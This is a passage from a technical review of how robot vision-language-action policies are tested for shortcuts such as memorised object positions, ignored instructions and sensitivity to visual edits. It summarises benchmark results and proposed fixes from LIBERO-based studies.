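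The results differ in the other suites. The table shows how often the gripper first closed on the requested object, then how often the policy completed the task.

| Policy | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2%, 0.6% | 29.6%, 0.0% | 85.4%, 27.6% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0%, 0.0% | 24.8%, 0.0% | 88.8%, 0.0% |
| π0 | 0.0%, 0.2% | 22.8%, 14.0% | 90.0%, 8.4% |
| π0.5 | 22.0%, 16.6% | 75.8%, 33.2% | 90.0%, 45.2% |

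SmolVLA completed no tasks in the object or spatial suites, but in the spatial suite it went to the right bowl nearly nine times in ten. All four policies did so at similar rates, which suggests that many of those swaps moved something else, such as the plate, and left the bowl in place. The robot may then have carried the bowl to the plate's old location, but the first grasp can't show that. A success rate of zero after a swap therefore doesn't prove that the arm returned to the target's old location.

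How far the object is moved also affects performance. Zhang and colleagues moved three goal-suite objects to new places and left the old places empty. When the object had moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached it every time but completed only 47.5% of the tasks, so those failures happened after it reached the object. When the object had moved more than 30 cm, π0.5 reached it in only 24% of rollouts.

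Zhang and colleagues also investigated why π0.5 returns to the old location when the target is in view. The instruction can affect the robot's actions through the image, when the network uses the object's name to pick out the part of the image it acts on, or it can affect them directly. They blocked each route in turn and counted reaches to the moved target, excluding any that ended at another task's usual location. With both routes open, π0.5 made 29 such reaches in 200 rollouts. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 rollouts in the original scenes.

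So π0.5 can find the moved object, but the words of the instruction also pull the arm towards the place where that object stood in training. The researchers used this result to correct the policy without retraining it. π0.5 refines random noise into an action in small steps, each following a predicted direction $v$, which they replaced with

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5\,(v - v_{\text{image}}) - (v - v_{\text{direct}})$$

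where $v_{\text{image}}$ and $v_{\text{direct}}$ are the predictions with the image route and the direct route blocked. This strengthens the effect of the first route and cancels that of the second. Success on the object suite after a swap rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights using some of the starting states that they later tested on, so the gain may be slightly inflated. It still counts against lack of skill as the full explanation, because the correction taught the policy no new movements.

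Zhou and colleagues are therefore right that current policies rely heavily on remembered locations, but "rote memorization of action sequences" is too strong a description of π0.5. It adjusts to small shifts, and its ability to find the object competes with its memory of the location.

Varying object positions in training may not be enough to prevent position shortcuts. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) tested VLAs on picking tasks with increasingly varied object positions. When objects could be anywhere in the workspace, the policies still reached and grasped coherently, but they mostly failed to target the object named in the instruction.

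RageVLA succeeded in 94% of object-suite rollouts after a swap. Singh and Kanjilal trained it on about 130,000 simulated demonstrations with rearranged scenes, and a separate detector gives it a list of objects and their positions. They didn't test the new data and the detector separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. The detector recognises only LIBERO's objects, and Singh and Kanjilal have not tried the policy on a real robot. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports success rates of 20% to 58% across the four suites after a swap, also well above most earlier policies.

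Singh and Kanjilal tested RageVLA for memorisation by shuffling the positions in its object list, so that each object was listed at another's location, while leaving LIBERO's original scenes and camera images unchanged. A memorised reach would still have worked, but success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they removed the list entirely, success stayed at 96.5% because the policy could manage with its other inputs, so removal alone would have suggested that RageVLA didn't use the list.

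### Conflicting claims about wording

Zhou and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of rewording instructions. In their introduction, they write that the models cannot correctly follow slightly rephrased instructions. Later they show a policy that picks up the salad dressing whether the instruction is the original, a paraphrase or "xxx", and conclude that it ignores the words. Their tables support the later account. Once the 90% average is corrected, rewording lowered no policy's success rate by more than two points on any suite. The sentence in the introduction may refer to instructions that name a different object, where average success was 2% or less.

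The test itself may also be faulty. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's code takes each instruction from the name of the task file, and the benchmark's edits don't change that name. The usual test programs therefore give the policy the original instruction even when the task file contains a new one. The rewording test would then repeat the ordinary test, and the changed-task test would score the policy on a goal it never received. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores this affects.

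They cite an independent re-evaluation of π0.5 that used the correct instructions. Success with reworded instructions was still 96%, but success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%. The position scores don't have this problem, because moving an object doesn't change the instruction.

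## Instructions: asking for a different task in a familiar scene

LIBERO-PRO's code may have given some policies the old instruction in its changed-task test. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs scene layouts from LIBERO's training data with instructions for different tasks the robot could do there.

The 50 new tasks form four suites, with 50 rollouts per task:

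- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in the original task.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in the LIBERO training data.

Some CF-Long results, such as 62.9%, are possible with 450 rollouts but not with 500, so the scores may leave out one of CF-Long's ten tasks.

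### Scoring the new task and the old one

A robot that scores 13% on a new instruction might be fumbling, standing still or completing the wrong task. LIBERO-CF scores every rollout against both the new task and the one demonstrated in that scene. For each task, it reports the success rate and the grounding rate, which is the share of rollouts in which the gripper touches the relevant object. The table shows averages across the four suites.

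| Policy | Touches new target | Completes new task | Touches old target | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

The last column shows that OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in nearly four out of five rollouts, so its 0.4% success rate on the new task doesn't reflect an inability to manipulate objects. The column also helps explain failures in CF-OOD, where a policy might fail because it doesn't recognise the new object or can't grip it. π0.5 completed the old task in 69.6% of those rollouts, so in most of its failures it did the old task rather than trying and failing at the new one.

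The grounding rate is a generous measure, because the gripper can touch both objects in one rollout. In CF-Long, π0.5 touched the new target in 51.6% of rollouts and the old one in 58.4%, so it touched both in some rollouts. It completed only 15.8% of the new tasks. The success rate alone would understate the instruction's influence on where the arm went, but some of the touches may have been accidental.

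The exact percentages depend on the trained copy and the choice of tasks. In CF-Object, π0.5 completed 5.8% of the new tasks and 66.8% of the old ones. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.5% and 69.5% when the instruction named another visible object in LIBERO's object suite. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports 28% and 30% on the same suite, with neither task completed in the other 42% of rollouts. In all three experiments, π0.5 mostly failed to do what the instruction asked, but the rate at which it did the old task instead ranged from 30% to 69.5%.

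The problem also occurs on physical robots. Jiang and colleagues found that, in six real scenes, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of rollouts and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, in 94.2%.

### Checking the explanation

If a policy can identify the task from the scene alone, it should still succeed without an instruction. Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from LIBERO's original tasks, much as Fei and colleagues had used blank instructions in LIBERO-Plus.

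| Policy | Average with instruction | Average without | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

(The last four columns show success without an instruction.)

OpenVLA-OFT didn't need instructions in three of the four suites. The same can happen outside LIBERO. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with them. *LangForce* attributes the small gap to test scenes that closely resemble the training scenes.

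π0's drop to 18.5% is harder to interpret. It could mean that π0 follows instructions, or only that missing text disrupts a network that has always received some. The second explanation has some support. In CF-Object, π0 completed the old task in 45.0% of rollouts, although it solved only 26.8% of the object suite with no instruction. Apparently a command naming the wrong object was more useful to it than no command at all. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with π0.5 on the object suite. Replacing the nouns in the instruction with random ones barely changed its success (98.2% to 96.6%), but replacing the whole sentence with an unrelated one lowered it to 64.9%. The policy seems to need a sentence that resembles a familiar command, even if the nouns are wrong.

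Fang and colleagues also removed the old target from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. If the old target had been drawing the arm away, removing it should help the policy follow the new instructions.

| Policy | Touches new target: old target present → removed | Completes new task: old target present → removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
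| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Average success doubled without further training once the old target was removed, so the policies could already do many of the tasks they had been failing. They had most likely failed because they tended to reach for the old target. However, removing any object leaves fewer wrong things to grasp, and the experiment has no control in which a different object is removed. Even without the old target, the policies failed 60% of the new tasks on average, so this tendency can't explain all the failures.

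### Why the goal suite is the exception

Without instructions, the two strongest policies scored about 10% on the goal suite. Its ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that always did the same task would score 10%. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested this possibility by checking after every step whether the policy had completed any of the ten tasks. With a blank instruction, π0.5 completed the task being scored in 9% of rollouts, but it completed at least one of the ten in 94%, most often putting the bowl on the plate.

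Whether OpenVLA-OFT follows a changed instruction depends on the task suite. Xie and Alanwar kept the starting state fixed and gave the policy the instruction for another task in the scene. It did the requested task in 97% of rollouts on the goal suite, but in at most 1% on the object suite, where each target has its own arrangement of surrounding objects. A single policy trained on all four suites scored 98% and 0%, so training separate policies doesn't explain the difference.

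In the goal suite, a policy can fit the demonstrations only by using the instruction, but in the object suite it can use the layout. This explains the pattern well, but the suites also differ in other ways that might contribute to it. Xie and Alanwar tried to test the cause directly by painting a coloured square in the corner of every goal-suite training image, with one colour per task, so that the square identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. The policy didn't learn to use the square. When the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction in 92% of rollouts, compared with 93% for a copy trained without squares.

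A redundant visual cue therefore doesn't always override the instruction. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the pretrained model could already use instructions well enough to fit the data, so the square added little. The square also changed the image far less than the camera shifts that overrode instructions in Xing and colleagues' experiments.

Obeying a swapped instruction in the goal suite is also less of an achievement than it first appears, because the policy has already practised every one of those tasks in the same scene. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, left two of the ten tasks out of π0.5's training, though the objects in them still appeared in other tasks. They then trained it briefly on a few demonstrations of the missing tasks. Its success rate on them was 27% after ten training steps, 31% after 100 and 91% after 1,000,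 and the early successes came mostly from one of the two tasks.

Training on more tasks per scene should help, but the improvement may be uneven. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) added demonstrations of new tasks in existing layouts. Success on new instructions rose from 0% to 90% with training on a single task, but only to 28% with training on many.

### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues also tried to make existing policies follow instructions better. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, adapts a technique that makes image generators follow text more closely. It predicts two actions from the same images, one with the instruction ($a_{\text{cond}}$) and one without ($a_{\text{uncond}}$), and exaggerates the difference:

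$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives the policy's ordinary action, and a larger value gives the instruction more influence. Suppose the images alone would send the gripper 10 cm to the left, towards the old target, and the instruction reduces this to 6 cm. With $\omega = 1.5$, the gripper moves 4 cm to the left. If the instruction had changed the prediction by only a millimetre, guidance would add another half a millimetre.

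The prediction without an instruction can come from the same policy with its text removed, or from a second policy trained only on images. Using the image-only policy usually worked better. The table shows results for that version, with $\omega = 3$ for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the others.

| Policy | Touches new target | Completes new task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
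| π0 | 28.8% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% → 41.0% | 13.8% → 17.1% | 39.3% → 31.1% |

With guidance, all four policies touched the right object more often, even though they received no new demonstrations of the requested tasks. The instruction must therefore already have been shifting their actions in roughly the right direction, but too weakly, which supports the shortcut explanation.

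The gains from guidance were modest. π0.5's success on the old task fell by 24.7 points, while its success on the new task rose by only 8.5. Much of the drop came from rollouts that now completed neither task. Some policies may lack the movement that the new task needs, and guidance can't supply it. Exaggerating an action can also make it less accurate, and Fang and colleagues found that large values of $\omega$ harmed manipulation.

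One variant of the method trains a single network to predict both with and without the text, by randomly removing the text from some training examples, as is common for image generators. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way, its success on new CF-Spatial tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and it completed the old task in 86.5% of rollouts. Training without text had given it practice at inferring the task from the scene.

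They then tested π0.5 on a physical arm, training it on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of most alternatives. When told to pick up the leftmost of three identical cups, the robot reached for the middle cup, its usual target, in eight of ten rollouts without guidance and seven with it. In another scene, it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, it often added the banana anyway.

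Extra demonstrations helped more than guidance did. Adding up the results for four alternative tasks, with ten rollouts each, gives these totals:

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| One | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Two | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Adding only two demonstrations of each alternative task to 20 of the main task raised success from 3 to 22. This fits the explanation from the goal suite, since the scene no longer identified a single task. But the added demonstrations also taught the robot how to do the alternatives, so the experiment can't separate the two benefits.

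### Making the visual cue harder to use

Gerigk and colleagues change what the policy learns, whereas guidance leaves the original policy as it is. They train the network's visual part against a task classifier, a method they call "task scrubbing". Despite the name, the method doesn't remove the cue, since a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features after training. The researchers think the cue lost influence because its representation kept changing during training.

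They also tried a more obvious remedy, penalising the network for attending to the image. By their measure, the instruction then accounted for over 90% of the combined influence of instruction and visual cue on the network's internal action features. Yet π0 took the shortcut in 68% of swapped rollouts, and π0.5 in 79%. Measuring a network's internal sensitivity to language is evidently a poor substitute for testing what the robot does.

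Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly from the features of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, even though both policies usually went for the old one. This accuracy is less surprising given that they took the features from the instruction itself, which names the object. The result shows that the networks retain the name, but it doesn't explain why the name has so little effect on the action.

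Scrubbing also worked with other cues. In a simulated task where the background colour had indicated where to put a block, success on swapped pairings rose from zero to 62% for π0 and from zero to 39% for π0.5, but π0.5's success on the trained pairings fell from 97% to 57%. On a real two-armed robot, where cup colour and background were both paired with the task, SmolVLA improved from 47.5% to 92.5%. Each of these experiments involved only two tasks, so they don't show whether scrubbing would help in LIBERO-CF, where the scene has to be separated from many tasks at once.

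### What each change to an instruction can show

Researchers often group paraphrases, blank text, nonsense and new goals together as "language perturbations", but these edits have different effects on the correct action.

| Edit | Correct response | What a pass can mean | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or translation | Do the same task | The policy understood the words or didn't need them | The policy uses the text but can't handle this wording |
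| Blank text | Don't start | The policy recognises that it has no task | The policy chooses a task from the scene or from habit |
| Nonsense, or "do something" | Don't start, or ask | The policy recognises that the text specifies no task | The policy treats any text as permission to act |
| Another task practised in this scene | Do the new task | The instruction selects among known tasks | The policy doesn't use the instruction to choose |
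| A feasible task not practised in this scene | Do the new task | The instruction can override the scene's usual task | A shortcut if the robot does the old task; otherwise perhaps a lack of skill |

A policy that ignores its instructions passes the first test and fails the rest. Results with translated instructions show how passing the first test can be mistaken for understanding. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) gave OpenVLA-OFT instructions in nine languages other than English. With French instructions, it succeeded in 97.6% of rollouts on the object suite but only 15.2% on the goal suite, where it had to understand the instruction.

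Paraphrase tests are more informative in the goal suite, though the result depends on the paraphrase. Zhan and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 95.0% of rollouts with simple synonyms but 30.4% with roundabout descriptions, such as calling a wine bottle a sealed container for pouring grape-based drinks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared several policies on a separate set of paraphrases and found success rates from 51% to 82%, with the policy that had the best LIBERO-Plus average ranking only fourth.

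Researchers disagree most about how to interpret success with blank text. Fang and colleagues treat it as evidence of a shortcut, while Zhan and colleagues count it as robustness and include it in their average score. Zhan and colleagues use nearly the same guidance formula as Fang and colleagues, and report that it raised π0's success with blank text from 25.2% to 63.4%. The formula can't easily explain that gain, because when the instruction is blank, the predictions with and without it should be identical, leaving no difference to amplify. The improvement may come from some other change in training.

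Zhan and colleagues also write that their method may make a robot hesitate when told to "do something", which they consider safer than guessing. But in their results, the success rate for that instruction rose from 26.25% to 62.5%. "Success" here means completing a task that nobody specified, so if the robot should wait, the higher rate is worse.

By that standard, all six policies that Jang and colleagues tested on the goal suite failed. They counted a robot as staying still only if it touched nothing, completed nothing and moved less than 5 cm. No policy ever stayed still when the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx". With a blank instruction, five policies completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of rollouts. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed almost nothing but still reached for the stove.

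Two of the six policies were versions of GR00T N1.7. When given the instruction for another task they had practised, they did that task in 92% and 96% of rollouts, so they were using the text. But when told to do something impossible, such as eat the cream cheese, they still completed some other task in 61% and 73% of rollouts, so the instruction influenced only which task they did.

Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six policies. Jang and colleagues had more success with a check outside the policy, which compared the first action predicted with the given instruction to the one predicted with blank text and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This stopped five of the policies in at least 96% of rollouts without a proper task, and wrongly stopped them in at most 5% of rollouts with one. The check was unreliable for π0.5, blocking 22% of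 proper instructions and letting through 34% of the "xxx" rollouts. The tasks it often blocked included the one π0.5 does most when it has no instruction, where the correct action and the habitual one look alike.

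## Distractors and lighting: measuring how far the predicted action moves

In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) edited the lighting, background or stray objects in images of recorded scenes and measured offline how far a policy's predicted action moved. Jang and colleagues' check also compared pairs of predicted actions, but it changed the instruction instead of the image.

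### Two images of the same moment

A simulator can render the same moment of a demonstration with two different appearances. Let $x_t$ be the positions of the robot and objects at time $t$, and let $\eta$ be everything that affects only how the scene looks. The camera image is then $g(x_t, \eta)$, and the policy also receives the robot's own state $q_t$. The tester changes the appearance from $\eta_c$ to $\eta_n$ while keeping $x_t$ and $q_t$ fixed, which gives an original input $s_t^c$ and an edited input $s_t^n$.

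The edit preserves the task if the expert's action $a^*$ is the same for both:

$$a^*(s_t^c) = a^*(s_t^n)$$

If this holds, a policy has no reason to change its action either. Action drift measures how much it does so, averaged over a set of moments $\mathcal{T}$ from one demonstration:

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \big\lVert N(a_t^n) - N(a_t^c) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $a_t^c$ and $a_t^n$ are the policy's predictions for the original and edited inputs. $N$ rescales each part of the action using its statistics in the training demonstrations, so that a part measured in degrees doesn't outweigh one measured in metres.

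Suppose an action has two parts, a forward movement with a standard deviation of 2 cm and a wrist rotation with a standard deviation of 10°. A tester adds a bottle at the edge of the scene and compares predictions at three moments.

| Moment | Original image | Edited image | Rescaled change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 cm, 5° | 4.2 cm, 13° | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 cm, 5° | 2.6 cm, 9° | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 |
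| 3 | 1.0 cm, 0° | 1.0 cm, 0° | 0, 0 | 0 |

The drift is the average distance between the policy's predictions on the original and edited images, here 0.5. It doesn't measure whether either prediction matches the demonstrator's action. If the demonstrator had moved 4.2 cm and 13° at the first moment, the policy would have been right on the edited image and wrong on the original, but the drift would be the same.

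### How well drift ranked the conditions

D'urso and colleagues tested ACT, a policy that predicts a short run of actions at a time, on two simulated tasks. In cube transfer, one arm picks up a cube and hands it to another arm. The policy for this task learned from 50 demonstrations. In cube stacking, a single arm puts a green cube on a yellow one, and the policy learned from 200. They tested each policy under 22 conditions, made up of four kinds of edit at four levels of severity plus six combinations, with 100 new episodes per condition.

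| Edit | Success, cube transfer | Success, cube stacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Colours and textures of the table and background | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Direction of light and shadows | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Blue distractors near the target | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Surface under the cubes, such as a grey cloth | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Combinations | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Mean of all 22 conditions | 0.30 | 0.32 |

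The two means are nearly equal, but the policies have different weaknesses. Distractors alone caused every stacking attempt to fail. In cube transfer, new colours reduced performance the most.

Combining edits didn't always make the task harder. In cube transfer, the combinations averaged 0.39, while new colours alone averaged 0.09. Five of the six combinations include new colours, so at least one of them must have been easier than its colour change alone. Perhaps the cloth covered part of the table that had misled the policy, but the study doesn't test this.

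Conditions with higher drift generally had higher failure rates. The Spearman rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orderings agree completely, was 0.88 for cube transfer and 0.95 for cube stacking. A high correlation was easier to reach for stacking because the policy failed almost every time under ten of the 22 conditions (the distractors and the combinations). A measure that separated those ten from the other twelve and ordered each group at random would score roughly 0.75 to 0.8. Drift scored higher, so it also carried information about the order within the groups.

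Computing the drift took about 15 minutes on a workstation graphics card, whereas measuring the failure rates directly took 2,200 rollouts per task. But a ranking only shows which conditions to worry about first, not how much drift is acceptable or what the success rate will be.

D'urso and colleagues did not use a real robot. The closest hardware evidence comes from *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which used an image-generation model to edit stored camera images for 12 conditions, then measured how far the edited images lay from ordinary ones in the policy's internal features. Over 500 real trials with two policies, the resulting rankings of the conditions had correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with actual success. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do much more harm than a person standing nearby. However, a new table height requires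 a different movement, so the score measures unfamiliarity in general, not only responses to irrelevant changes.

In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) had earlier used a measure much like drift on a real arm. They blurred each irrelevant object in the camera image and erased it if the blur moved the predicted action by at least 2 mm. With five distractors on the table, this restored the policy Octo to its normal success rate of 67%. Erasing every irrelevant object did not, probably because Octo was trained on cluttered scenes and an emptier one was unlike them.

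### Repairing the policy as a check

If drift reveals real weaknesses, training on high-drift examples should make the policy more robust. D'urso and colleagues tested this by further training the policy on a small number of edited images paired with the demonstrator's original actions.

Choosing only the examples with the highest drift might select the same problem many times. The researchers therefore summarised how each part of the action changed in example $i$ as a list of numbers $r_i$, and looked for a set $\mathcal{R}$ of at most $K$ examples that maximised

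$$\sum_{i} w_i \max_{j \in \mathcal{R}} A(r_i, r_j)$$

$A$ is large when two examples change the action in similar ways, so the sum is large when most examples in the pool have a close match in the chosen set. The weights $w_i$ can prioritize examples with high drift.

The table shows mean success on the original 22 conditions and on new versions of the edits, with different colours, shadow angles and distractors.

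| Examples added | Transfer, original edits | Transfer, new edits | Stacking, original edits | Stacking, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 20 or 30 at random | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 20 or 30 with the highest drift | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 20 or 30 with varied responses | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 500 at random | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

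(The smaller sets contain 20 examples for transfer and 30 for stacking.)

The cube-transfer results support treating drift as a sign of weakness, since the highest-drift examples helped much more than random ones. In stacking, they helped barely more than random ones, and a random set balanced across the kinds of edit did just as well as the highest-drift set (0.63). The advantage in stacking came from covering different responses, not from the size of the drift alone.

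The 0.96 also overstates the repair, because the training and test examples came from the same 22 conditions. On new edits, the advantage over random selection remained large in cube transfer but was only 0.06 in stacking. These results are averages over three training seeds, too few for D'urso and colleagues to claim statistical significance.

### Checking that an edit preserves the task

Drift is evidence of a weakness only if the correct action is the same in both images. D'urso and colleagues constrained their edits by hand to ensure this. For distractors, though, their stated assumption is that the added objects are not targets and don't change the objective. An object in the arm's path would satisfy that assumption and still make the demonstrated movement wrong.

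Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) used more explicit checks when building the 6,000 simulated cluttered scenes in *Distracted Robot*. They excluded objects that made the instruction ambiguous, kept the others a minimum distance from the target, and discarded scenes in which the target was more than half hidden or impossible to grasp. π0's success rate still fell from 71.1% to 47.0%, but the policy also hit a distractor in 84.0% of the scenes. The checks kept the target accessible but did not keep the original path clear, so in some scenes the correct action was probably a detour.

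The repair experiment gives some evidence that the demonstrator's original actions usually remained suitable after the CSIRO edits. After training on 500 random examples paired with those actions, the policy scored 1.00 under every cube-transfer condition and at least 0.75 under every stacking condition. The distractors that had reduced its stacking score to zero therefore did not make the task impossible.

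Replaying the demonstrated movement in the edited scene is a more direct check. In *RoCoDA*, Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues (2024) use a similar check when they generate training data by moving objects and adjusting the recorded movements to match. They run each new demonstration in the simulator and discard it if it fails. Replay would reveal a blocked path or a cloth thick enough to spoil the grasp, but not information missing from the camera image, because a replayed movement doesn't depend on the camera.

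A shadow can carry information that a policy needs. Kim, He and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomously Navigating a Surgical Tool Inside the Eye by Learning from Demonstration*, trained a network to guide a needle to a chosen point on the retina of an artificial eye, using a single camera above it. As the needle approaches the retina, its tip and its shadow converge, which gives the network a cue to depth. If a tester erased the shadow, replaying the same movement would still reach the target, but the network would have lost evidence it needed, so a change in its action would not prove that it had taken a shortcut.

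D'urso and colleagues acknowledge that shadows and surface textures can show where an object is, and two of their four kinds of edit change these cues. Moving the light is less drastic than erasing a shadow, because the new shadow still fits the scene. But a policy that misreads the new shadow may be poor at judging position under unfamiliar light, rather than using the light to choose its action.

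Which objects are irrelevant can also change during a task. When the arm reaches for the green cube, the position of the yellow cube doesn't affect the grasp, but it later determines where the green cube should go. Ameperosa and colleagues therefore divide each demonstration wherever the gripper opens or closes, and decide separately for each phase which objects matter.

Edited photographs need a further check because the edit may be faulty. Majumdar and colleagues generated four versions of each image and had a vision-language model choose the best or reject them all, but their lighting edits still left the old shadows in place, and an added object could look inconsistent between the overhead and wrist cameras. A policy might respond to these errors rather than to the intended change.

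### What drift can miss

Drift measures the size of a change in the predicted action but not its direction, so moving 3 cm away from a bottle can produce the same score as moving 3 cm into it. The change may also be a valid alternative, such as passing an object on the other side.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, show that path changes and task failures often do not coincide. They compared complete simulated paths before and after five kinds of edit, including added objects and different brightness. With a tolerance of 10 cm, 7,822 cases either broke the expected relation between the two paths or failed the task. The paths broke the relation in 3,527 cases where the robot still completed the task and in 3,655 where it failed. In the other 640, the robot failed although the paths met the relation. Doubling the tolerance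 reduced the first group to 1,991 but raised the last to 1,776, so no single threshold removed both kinds of disagreement. The counts include two kinds of edit that should have changed the path.

Some of the changed paths were harmful even though the robot completed the task. Two experts watched a sample of the cases and found collisions and unstable movements, as well as paths that were merely inefficient.

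Averaging can hide a brief but serious error. If an edit makes the gripper open early at one of 40 sampled moments, and the distance is 2.0 there and zero elsewhere, the drift is only 0.05. For policies that generate actions from random noise, D'urso and colleagues recommend estimating drift from several predictions instead of one.

Stored images also leave out situations created by a policy's own actions. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared offline scores with 930 rollouts on a real arm. The diffusion policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, mostly because the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations couldn't reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved. Cowling measured error against the demonstrator's actions, but a drift test on the same images would also leave out these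 situations.

A low drift score is also weak evidence that one policy is better than another. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 offline measures, including sensitivity to small changes in the robot's state, with about 1,700 real attempts to grasp and insert a cable connector. Only five measures reliably tracked insertion success, and only within one family of policies. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted motion was. None of the 67 tracked grasping success. D'urso and colleagues asked only which conditions are worst for a given policy, so their high correlations don't extend to choosing between policies.

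The comparison would be especially misleading for a policy that ignores its camera, because the policy's drift would be zero under every visual edit. To detect such a policy, a tester needs a score that also penalizes failure to respond to edits that change the task.

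## Testing stability and responsiveness together: GroundFscore

GroundFscore is an offline score that penalizes a policy both for reacting to edits that preserve the task and for failing to react to edits that change it. Liu and colleagues introduced it in *PerturBot*, along with a method of the same name for training VLAs to rely less on shortcuts.

### Three shortcuts that successful demonstrations teach

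The first shortcut, "salience capture", is to reach for whatever object is close to the wrist camera. During a demonstration, the operator steers the gripper towards the target, so the object that fills the wrist camera's view is nearly always the right one.

In "noun lock-in", an object's name triggers the action paired with it in training, even if the verb has changed. A robot that has only ever picked up the bowl may grasp it when told to push it.

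In "motor inertia", the gripper closes on nothing and the arm lifts anyway, because a lift followed every grasp in the demonstrations. As in the copycat problem, the policy continues a familiar sequence regardless of what has happened.

Information theory helps explain why more demonstrations may not help. Let $d$ be a decision, such as which object to grasp, $s$ the shortcut cue and $e$ the evidence that should settle the decision. The information that the evidence adds once the policy knows the cue is

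$$I(d; e \mid s) = I(d; e) - \text{redundancy}$$

where the redundancy is the information about $d$ that the cue duplicates. In salience capture and noun lock-in, the cue duplicates nearly everything. If "bowl" always comes with "pick up", the verb adds nothing to the noun. In motor inertia, the decision never varies, so $I(d; e)$ is itself about zero. Further demonstrations of the same kind leave both problems in place.

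The remedies differ too. Adding a distractor to the wrist camera's view makes the cue less reliable without changing the correct action, so the recorded action still works as the label. But a policy can't learn what to do after an empty grasp unless some recording shows the correct response.

PerturBot changes the training data in three ways. An image-generation model adds distractors to wrist-camera images, away from the gripper's path. A vision-language model writes detailed captions of the recorded movements. Operators also record 200 episodes of random motion and 200 of deliberately failed attempts. The researchers cut these episodes into segments and label each segment with what the arm actually did. None of these episodes shows a recovery from a failed grasp.

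### Combining two measurements

GroundFscore uses two kinds of edit for each of three inputs.

| Input | Edit that should not change the action | Edit that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | A distractor appears away from the arm's path | The target moves |
| Instruction | A paraphrase replaces the original wording | The instruction names another object |
| Robot's own state | The arm reaches the same pose by another approach | The gripper has closed on nothing |

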